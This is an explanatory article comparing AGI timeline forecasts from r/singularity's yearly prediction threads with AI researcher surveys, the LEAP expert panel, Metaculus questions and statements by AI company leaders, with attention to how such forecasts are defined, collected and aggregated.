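# r/singularity's "Singularity Predictions" threads compared with Metaculus, expert surveys and lab leaders' AI timelines

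## The Reddit threads and what is known of their forecasts

r/singularity is a forum on the discussion website Reddit where members talk about artificial intelligence and the possibility that it will soon transform human life. Reddit calls such a forum a subreddit. Members post links or text, other members reply, and anyone with an account can vote posts and replies up or down. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of posts from eleven subreddits, describes r/singularity as a technology-focused community that also takes up speculative questions about the future of humanity. The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, puts its membership at roughly 4.0 million and ranks it first by size among the AI communities it lists.

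Each year a Reddit user named kevinmise starts a thread on r/singularity called "Singularity Predictions". Members reply with the years in which they expect AI to match humans and then to surpass them. A forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive is called a timeline. AI researchers, forecasting websites and the heads of AI companies also produce timelines, so one question is whether yearly predictions from interested members of the public add anything to theirs.

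Reddit blocked access to the 2024 and 2025 threads, so nothing below draws on their comments. Searches found no published tally of the answers and no independent account of kevinmise or the series, so any median year given for r/singularity's view would be a guess. It is still possible to examine what the members' terms mean, what kind of evidence a comment thread provides, how the community behind it has changed, and how someone with access could count the answers properly.

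### Three events and three dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The singularity is a hypothesised point after which AI-driven change is too fast or too deep to predict. A hypothetical commenter who writes "AGI 2027, ASI 2030, singularity 2035" is forecasting three different events, so the dates do not contradict each other.

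The gap between the first two dates, for AGI and ASI, is also a forecast. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 that included a question about this gap. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. They then estimated how likely it was that, once such machines existed, AI greatly better than every human in most professions would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Somebody with those views would put ASI well after AGI, whereas somebody who expects AI to improve itself very quickly might write the same year twice. A tally that takes the first year in each comment will mix the two events.

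AGI also has no single threshold. Müller and Bostrom used a typical human as the standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a much higher one, requiring a system to perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. One person could reasonably expect the two milestones to be several years apart, and readers can't tell which one a writer means by just "AGI 2027".

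"Singularity" is defined even less precisely. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, divides the idea into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and concludes that anyone who uses the word should first say which singularity they mean, since some versions involve artificial intelligence and others the amplification of human intelligence. The same problem arose in *quick polls on ai timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has a more specialised readership than Reddit. One commenter there gave 2040 for the "Year of Singularity", taking it to mean explosive physical growth, with physical resources doubling in a year or less. Another suggested that people start their comments with a full statement of their prediction, such as a 50% chance that a named event happens by 2029, so that readers would know what they meant.

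Some people think the date has already passed. The notes to Episode 85 (2026) of DAIR's sceptical podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared that we are already in "the Singularity". As he uses the term, the singularity could come before ASI, reversing the order in the invented answer above. Opinions on AGI vary just as widely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites researchers who saw "sparks" of it in 2023 and others who hold that current methods can never get there. Anyone counting the predictions in a thread therefore needs a way to handle both "already here" and "never".

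### What kind of evidence a comment thread is

Müller and Bostrom's poll is a useful contrast because its design was modest and they reported it in full, including whom they invited and how many didn't reply. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They sent a personal link to each of the roughly 300 people in three of the groups, which made answers from uninvited people very unlikely. They could reach the fourth group, a Greek professional association of about 250 members, only through its mailing list.

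A Reddit thread has no invitation list and so no response rate. The people who answer are those who noticed the thread and chose to reply, and people with a striking date to offer may reply more often. Commenters are also a small part of the membership. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, searched Reddit for comments with AI-related keywords between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of the 33,912 comments, more than any other subreddit. They came from 2,674 accounts at a time when the subreddit had over 955,000 members, which is fewer than three accounts per thousand members. The true share of active members was surely higher, since the search left out comments without a keyword, but most members were plainly readers.

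People who arrive late to a thread can read the earlier answers and see which ones other members have upvoted before choosing a year. If a well-argued "2027" collects hundreds of votes in the first hour, later commenters may move towards it, and a thousand replies may then contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Visible answers are therefore a drawback for anyone averaging the forecasts. But replies can correct factual mistakes, and free text lets people give reasons, which a web form with a drop-down menu does not. A thread may well be the better source for somebody who wants to know why enthusiasts expect AGI soon.

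Wording can also bias the answers. Müller and Bostrom kept "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire because terms already in circulation would tie it to particular groups or opinions. Instead, they defined a new term by what the machine could do. The Reddit threads, by contrast, are called "Singularity Predictions" and appear on a forum called r/singularity, so people who find the idea silly have little reason to open them.

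Nobody scores the forecasts in the Reddit threads. Members upvote comments they like at the time, whereas a forecasting site such as Metaculus grades its users on how their probabilities turn out. A community can still check some predictions by hand. *2025 in ai predictions*, a yearly post on the forum LessWrong, reviews predictions from past years and adds a "convenience sample" of new ones, meaning whatever was easy to find. A similar review of the Reddit threads would give members a track record, at least on near-term claims that have since come true or failed.

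r/singularity includes skeptics as well as believers. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter account of one month on the subreddit in 2026, describes a lot of hype, but also commenters who wanted to see robots fold laundry before they would be impressed. Members argued over the definitions of intelligence and consciousness, and over whether a mathematical result produced with a model's help should change their timelines. This is one writer's impression of one month, but it suggests that the dates predicted in a thread could vary widely.

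### A different crowd each year

A shift in the typical answer from one year's thread to the next would be weak evidence that members had changed their minds, because the subreddit's membership has changed so much.

The Hive Index's yearly counts of new members add up to about 129,000 for 2013 to 2021. The list has no figure for 2022, then shows 1.6 million joining in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024, 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in 2026 up to November. On these numbers, the subreddit was about 27 times as large at the end of 2024 as at the end of 2021, and about 97% of today's members arrived after 2021. The growth followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so many of the newcomers probably came because of chatbots and had no earlier interest in the singularity.

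The Hive Index credits the recent figures to GummySearch, a Reddit analytics tool. According to the marketing blog Create and Grow, GummySearch closed on 30 November 2025, so the origin of the 2026 figures is unclear. The blog also notes that Reddit began to display weekly visitors in September 2025. The earlier boom is better supported, because Qi and colleagues' count of over 955,000 in mid-2023 fits growth from the low hundreds of thousands to about 1.7 million by the end of that year.

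People also leave r/singularity or become more active elsewhere. Latin Times (2025) reported that r/accelerate's founders set it up as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical forums, and the newspaper named r/singularity as one of them. If the most enthusiastic members moved there, the typical date predicted on r/singularity could become later even if no one revised their forecast. Nobody has published figures on how many moved.

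An analyst with access to two years' threads could partly separate changed opinions from changed membership by finding the accounts that answered in both and comparing the dates each one gave. Any shift within that group would be a real change of mind, though the group would be small and would over-represent long-standing, committed members.

### How to count the answers

Most of the rules for turning loose statements about AI into comparable dates already exist. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found 95 predictions with timelines in a database of 257 published predictions and reduced each timeline to one year. Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which someone gave a 50% likelihood. Phrases such as "during this century" required judgement because they can mean a range or an end date. In a comment written in 2026, that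 phrase could be coded as either 2063 or 2100.

A sound tally starts by keeping one answer per user. In Qi and colleagues' data, the average r/singularity commenter appeared about two and a half times, so counting comments would give extra weight to people who comment often. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection, leaves out duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. For a Reddit thread, keeping the last prediction each account posts would be reasonable, though no rule will catch people with several accounts.

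The tally also needs separate columns for AGI and ASI dates. Armstrong counted dates for superintelligent AI as dates for human-level AI, arguing that his list had about as many predictions of below-human AI to balance them. There is no reason to expect that balance in a thread where members date AGI and ASI separately. A user who gives only an ASI date implies that AGI will arrive no later than that, but does not predict when.

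Answers such as ranges, "already here" and "never" need fixed rules. In an invented thread, five users answer the question of when AGI will arrive with "2027", "2026 to 2030", "2035", "never" and "not this century". The midpoint rule turns the range into 2028. The result then depends on how the last two answers are treated, since neither is a date. The median, which is the middle answer when all of them are put in order, can include them because they only have to be placed after the others. The last row of the table adds a sixth invented user, who thinks AGI has already arrived.

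| Rule | Answers in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "never" and "not this century" | 2027, 2028, 2035 | 2028 |
| Keep both as later than every date | 2027, 2028, 2035, later, later | 2035 |
| Keep both and add a user who writes "already here" | earlier, 2027, 2028, 2035, later, later | Between 2028 and 2035 |

The median forecast of these five people is 2035 with the two sceptics' answers included and 2028 without them, and a casual tally might not mention which was used. Including them is better, because a person who writes "never" has answered the question, and dropping that reply limits the forecast to people who already agree that AGI is coming. This choice matters more here than how the range "2026 to 2030" is treated. Reading the range as its first or last year moves the median to 2027 or 2030 if the sceptics are left out, but leaves it at 2035 if they are included.

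The same choice arises in professional surveys. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" but left those answers out of their averages. When they asked for the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, only 4.1% answered "never", so leaving them out changed little. For a 90% chance, 16.5% did, and leaving them out made the group look noticeably more confident than it was. Müller and Bostrom published the number of "never" answers, so readers can allow for the omission. A tally of a Reddit thread should also give that number, and if more than half the users say "never", it should report that there is no median date.

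A commenter who writes "2027" might mean the year they think AGI is most likely to arrive, the year by which they see an even chance of it, or the year by which they would be very surprised not to have it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked about three levels of probability, the median years for a 10% and a 90% chance were 53 years apart. Unless the commenter gives a probability, the analyst has to assume one, whichever counting rule they use.

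Assumptions like these can move a result by years. When AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, the median under Armstrong's reading stayed at 2030. AI Impacts then read the same statements another way, recording the latest year by which each person implied that AI was still unlikely and the earliest year by which they implied that it was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively. This method suits an answer like "not this century", which rules out the years to 2100 but makes no claim about later ones.

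Because the rules have so much influence, the analyst should settle them before looking at the answers. Armstrong gave this advice in *AI timeline prediction data* when he released the database, and he supplied a copy without his own estimates so that they wouldn't influence other readers. A second reader would also help. Qi and colleagues had two researchers independently sort 200 Reddit comments into positive, neutral and negative, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Dates are easier to code than moods, but two careful readers would still disagree on how to code "AGI by 2030, maybe, depending what you mean".

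## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Surveys require little of this interpretation because respondents answer a fixed question with numbers. One long-running series on AI timelines is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results from the first three waves are public, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares them.

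### Who answers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* sought responses from everyone who had published in the previous year in any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and one journal. The team found email addresses for 20,066 researchers. 1,607 messages bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 wave went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

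A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for invitation lists above 20,000 was about 10%. The bigger worry is that the 85% who didn't reply might hold different views. People with strong opinions about AI's future could be more likely to take part, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, which helps attract people with no particular interest in the subject. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially.

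Afterwards the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most such differences had no clear link to timelines, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

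Comparing careers and citation counts can't show whether people declined because of their opinions. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that in 2024 the team invited non-respondents to explain why they had refused. Only twelve did, and two of them included worries about the consequences of such research among their reasons. The respondents' background is more reassuring, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. The share is presumably far higher among people who reply to a thread called "Singularity Predictions".

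### From individual answers to one date

The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that no major disruption holds back science.

A random half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).

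Both versions ask about the same belief, so two large random groups should give roughly the same forecast. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point in 2040, while the fixed-years group put it in 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. A Reddit thread that asks for a year resembles the fixed-probabilities version, so the form of the question could explain part of any gap between r/singularity and the published survey date.

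To combine the answers, the analysts first turn each person's three points into a full curve that gives a probability of HLMI by every future year. They use a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100% at a pace that depends on the answers. They then average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability of HLMI within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for n respondents, the group forecast is:

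F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year F(t) reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance by 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement.

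One such call was how to count sceptics who answered "never", since a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually. In 2023 the analysts replaced "never" with 100 million years, which keeps the sceptics in the average and moves the date later. They also discarded 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, because an event that is 50% likely by 2040 can't be only 30% likely by 2050. About 200 published AI researchers gave answers of this kind.

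The table gives the 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The wider invitation list doesn't explain the jump, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the others. Even the question framing that produced later dates in 2023 gave a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the 2022 forecast for both framings combined.

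A single date also hides the researchers' uncertainty. In the 2023 forecast, the researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so a Reddit user who wrote "AGI 2027" that autumn chose a year they considered unlikely but possible. HLMI is a demanding standard because it includes physical work, such as wiring a house, that many definitions of AGI leave out.

The survey's median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll a decade earlier, the typical expert did not expect ASI to follow HLMI almost immediately.

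### Every task and every job

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet in 2023 the researchers' date for FAOL was 69 years later than their date for HLMI, and the gap was wider in both earlier waves. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so the gap doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves.

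*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Needing deployment would explain a delay, but respondents to the FAOL question, like those to the HLMI question, were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Some may have considered deployment anyway.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to choose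 a later year for all occupations.

Researchers in the survey also estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. The survey team projected that rate forward and found that the median area would get there in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because the calculation ignores any acceleration and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

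Whatever the cause, changing the question moved the forecast about five times as far as the events of 2022 and 2023 did. Anyone who cites 2047 as the year when experts expect AGI is using the answer to one of two questions, and the answer to the other was 2116. A prediction in a Reddit thread that doesn't define "AGI" could be about either question.

### An expert panel in 2026

The 2023 figures reflect what researchers thought within a year of ChatGPT's release. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 wave were "coming soon", but searches found no published results, and the AI Impacts blog lists none. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That finding concerns policy, so it can't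 be used to update the 2047 date.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to poll the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

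LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same publication instead defines the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it's not entirely clear how demanding a standard the panelists had in mind.

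The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as judged by a vote of the panel, would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI does exist by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

The assumption matters when these years are compared with other forecasts. A person who holds both of the median expert's views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the published points for 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But comparing "2050" directly with a date from a survey that includes the doubters is the same mistake as leaving every "never" out of a tally.

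LEAP's forecast of 2050 is three years later than the researcher survey's 2047, even though LEAP's question excludes physical work and allows higher costs. This gap does not show that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because the surveys polled different people and LEAP's question requires a product on the market, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

LEAP panelists also estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year when that will happen. A vote can settle this question, whereas nobody could directly test a system in every occupation. However, the answer depends on what panelists expect from their colleagues as well as from the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks the others will argue about it for five years, should answer 2040.

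An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand a forecast of this kind. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually pick each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the figure is an expected share of votes, not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", should answer 23% for "rapid" while believing its chance is zero.

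Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes it at length. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes the new version, which says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for a probability directly, although that is still the probability of a vote's outcome.

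A commenter on titotal's post also objected that the baseline scenario already assumed faster progress than Metaculus and an earlier expert survey predicted, which might have nudged panelists towards expecting more progress. The new wording doesn't address this objection. But the question asked only for the best match, so a panelist who expected even less progress could still choose "slow". It is unknown how much the descriptions influenced the answers.

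LEAP also polls members of the public, who expect slower progress than the specialists. It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the dates on r/singularity turn out to be early, it won't be because laypeople in general expect AI to advance quickly.

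### What a survey can measure

The researchers' answers depended on how the questions were worded, which we know only because the AI Impacts team gave different versions to random groups. Reddit users are probably just as sensitive to wording, but the effect can't be measured from a thread. The team could also at least partly check what the researchers who didn't respond were like, which isn't possible for Reddit users who didn't post.

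Researchers can also use a panel to distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responds. In the first and eighth LEAP waves, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Both groups' averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

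The dates may still be inaccurate. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that they disagree so widely that many of them must be far from the truth. Averaging their answers can cancel errors that point in different directions, but not an error that the whole group shares. The framing effects show that the way a question is asked can shift thousands of researchers' answers in the same direction.

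The LEAP panel seems to have been too cautious about at least one near-term measure. The evaluation group METR estimated that, as of 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success took human experts about 1.5 hours. The panel's median prediction for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so more than four-fifths of the predicted rise had happened in under three weeks.

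Survey results also take longer to reach readers. Grace and colleagues' journal article appeared two years after their respondents answered, while anyone can read a Reddit thread the day people post in it.

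## Metaculus forecasts and lab leaders' public dates

Metaculus is a forecasting website open to anyone. Its forecasts react as quickly as a Reddit thread, but everyone answers the same written question. About 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and about 1,900 have forecast when the first "general" AI will. They are volunteers, like Reddit commenters, but they have to state probabilities, and Metaculus combines their answers by a fixed rule and scores them.

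### From many curves to one date

On a question about a date, a forecaster draws a curve that gives the chance of the event by 2027, by 2030, by 2040 and so on. Metaculus bases its "community prediction" on the median of users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. As in the researcher survey, the headline date is where the combined forecast reaches 50%. In mid-2026 that date was 8 November 2030 for general AI, with a 25% chance by 26 March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Quoting only "2030" leaves out this range of eight and a half years, and the forecast gives a 50% chance that the true date falls outside it.

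Someone who forecast in 2021 and never came back counts for little under this rule. The date can therefore respond to news within days, but a rush of visitors after an impressive product launch can also move it while most forecasters leave their forecasts unchanged. Metaculus has also produced a second aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction", which favours people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes to offset common biases, according to a Metaculus review of its AI forecasts. Journalists usually quote AGI dates from the community prediction, which does not weight forecasters by skill.

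Metaculus bases forecasters' scores on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability p. Their expected score is 0.7 ln(p) + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.7, so they do best by reporting what they believe. Reporting 99% instead would raise their score by 0.35 if the event happened and lower it by 3.4 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a fixed "chance" forecast. Metaculus added a Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question and averages zero.

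Nobody has yet earned any of these points for forecasting AGI, because Metaculus awards them only when a question resolves, and the weak question is scheduled to stay open until 2200 unless it resolves sooner. Many of its forecasters have track records on elections or energy prices, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to AGI. The "spot" score will be especially odd because it grades only the forecast standing at a set moment, which for the weak question was 20 January 2020, two days after a user called Anthony opened it.

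### What would count as AGI

Both questions require a single unified system, so a game-playing program and a chatbot can't split the tests between them. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) describes its four conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person. The conditions for general AI, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, need only be achievable by some humans. The right-hand column compares each one with the everyday idea of AGI.

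| Question | Condition | Compared with everyday AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, with judges trying to tell machine from human | Harder in one way: a useful machine needn't pass for a person |
| Weak | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun to work out | Far easier |
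| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | Far easier |
| Weak | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Largely beside the point, though it does test learning |
| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Harder, for the same reason as the weak version |
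| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or its equivalent, from written instructions | Harder: most definitions leave out manual work |
| General | Average at least 90% on a large question-and-answer test covering many academic subjects | Easier: it tests knowledge, not work |
| General | Solve problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt | Easier: an exercise is much smaller than a software project |

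None of the eight conditions involves holding a job or even finishing a week-long project. According to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system could pass the benchmarks without being independent enough to replace workers. An AI could also do most office work and still fail the weak question because it couldn't learn the Atari game.

The Turing test may be keeping the weak question open. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it, whereas exam questions don't adapt to the candidate. Somebody also has to organise the test. Manifold, a rival forecasting site, has a copy of the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their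 system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Companies have little commercial reason to spend money on passing for human or building a toy Ferrari, so the questions could resolve some time after a system is capable of meeting the criteria.

### How the dates moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded the early medians. Most of the later medians come from dated copies of Metaculus's pages.

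| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | – | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
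| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Nearly all of the fall in Metaculus's AGI forecasts since 2022 came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. Over the next three years, that date varied between 2030 and 2033 and ended only about a year earlier than it was in 2023. The forecast date for weakly general AI is now twenty months later than it was in 2023.

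For February 2026, the newsletter *AGI Timelines* gives a median of 2031 for AGI, two years earlier than the April 2033 date on Metaculus's own page, which is the better authority. But the newsletter's description of a move towards earlier dates fits the figure Metaculus showed a few months later.

A third question is about how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence. In mid-2026, the median of 357 forecasters was 28. Added to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Medians from different groups don't necessarily add up, so this doesn't prove the forecasts are inconsistent. Many forecasters may simply expect superintelligence before a robot that can build the model car.

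### Two tests of the Metaculus dates

In 2023, the weak question's median was January 2026, but the question was still open in mid-2026. By itself this is a mild failure, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later.

In December 2024 the forecasters put weakly general AI two years away, and in late October 2025 they still did. The most likely explanation is that they came to see the question's conditions, particularly the Turing test, as the obstacle. The pattern would also make sense if they thought the chance was the same every month, about 2.8% for a two-year median. They would then learn nothing from a month without AGI about how close it is, and the date would slip by a month. But AI was improving quickly in 2025, and steady progress towards a goal ought to shorten the wait.

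The other test extrapolated the trend in the forecasts. One reader plotted each forecast for general AI against the day it was made and fitted a straight line. The predicted date was falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, so the line implied AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the predicted date was falling by 16 years per year, which implied arrival on 31 October 2023. Other readers objected that the history looked nothing like a line, since the date had drifted later through 2021, dropped steeply in early 2022 and then roughly levelled off. The question was still open after both dates had passed.

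A general reason to distrust this method is that a long fall in the forecasts does not show that the fall will continue. Forecasters who know that they will choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a long fall means that they were surprised, perhaps repeatedly, or slow to react.

### What the lab leaders have said

The heads of the big AI companies have mostly given earlier dates for general AI than Metaculus has, and each has used a different standard. jessicata, who compiles the yearly LessWrong review of AI predictions, collected statements that four of them made in 2025.

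Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave the earliest date and set the most demanding threshold. He said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive in 2025 and otherwise would come "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it quite likely that systems better than almost all humans at almost all tasks would exist within two to three years, so in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic itself expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and the ability to work alone for hours, days or even weeks. One reader of the review pointed out that this is a weaker claim than it seems, because Nobel-winning discoveries take years.

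OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. He didn't define AGI in the quoted remark. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said three to five years, which means 2028 to 2030. He set an unusual test, that the system should come up with its own conjectures, such as a new Riemann hypothesis, or work out relativity from what Einstein knew. Proving existing conjectures would not be enough, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't meet his test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the only one of the five to give a numerical probability, a 50% chance of AGI within three years.

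By September 2026 some executives were saying that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang declared this after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man cited a definition or a test. As one of the developers, Brockman could resolve the general question with a statement, but only if he said that the system meets the listed criteria, including the model car.

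### Their record and their interests

Several of the leaders' earlier dates have passed. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which jessicata marks as mostly false. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marks that false "in the relevant sense", though readers disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or useful work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both as misses, along with Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true. But the site covers the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims are more likely to fail.

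They look better when compared with other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also cites results that AI Impacts has posted from its December 2024 survey wave, in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proposed AI-written solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

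The company leaders erred in the other direction, predicting slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. If the same delay ratio applied to longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, Amodei's 2025 forecast of two to three years would become 2027 to 2034. Metaculus's 2030 falls in the middle of that range.

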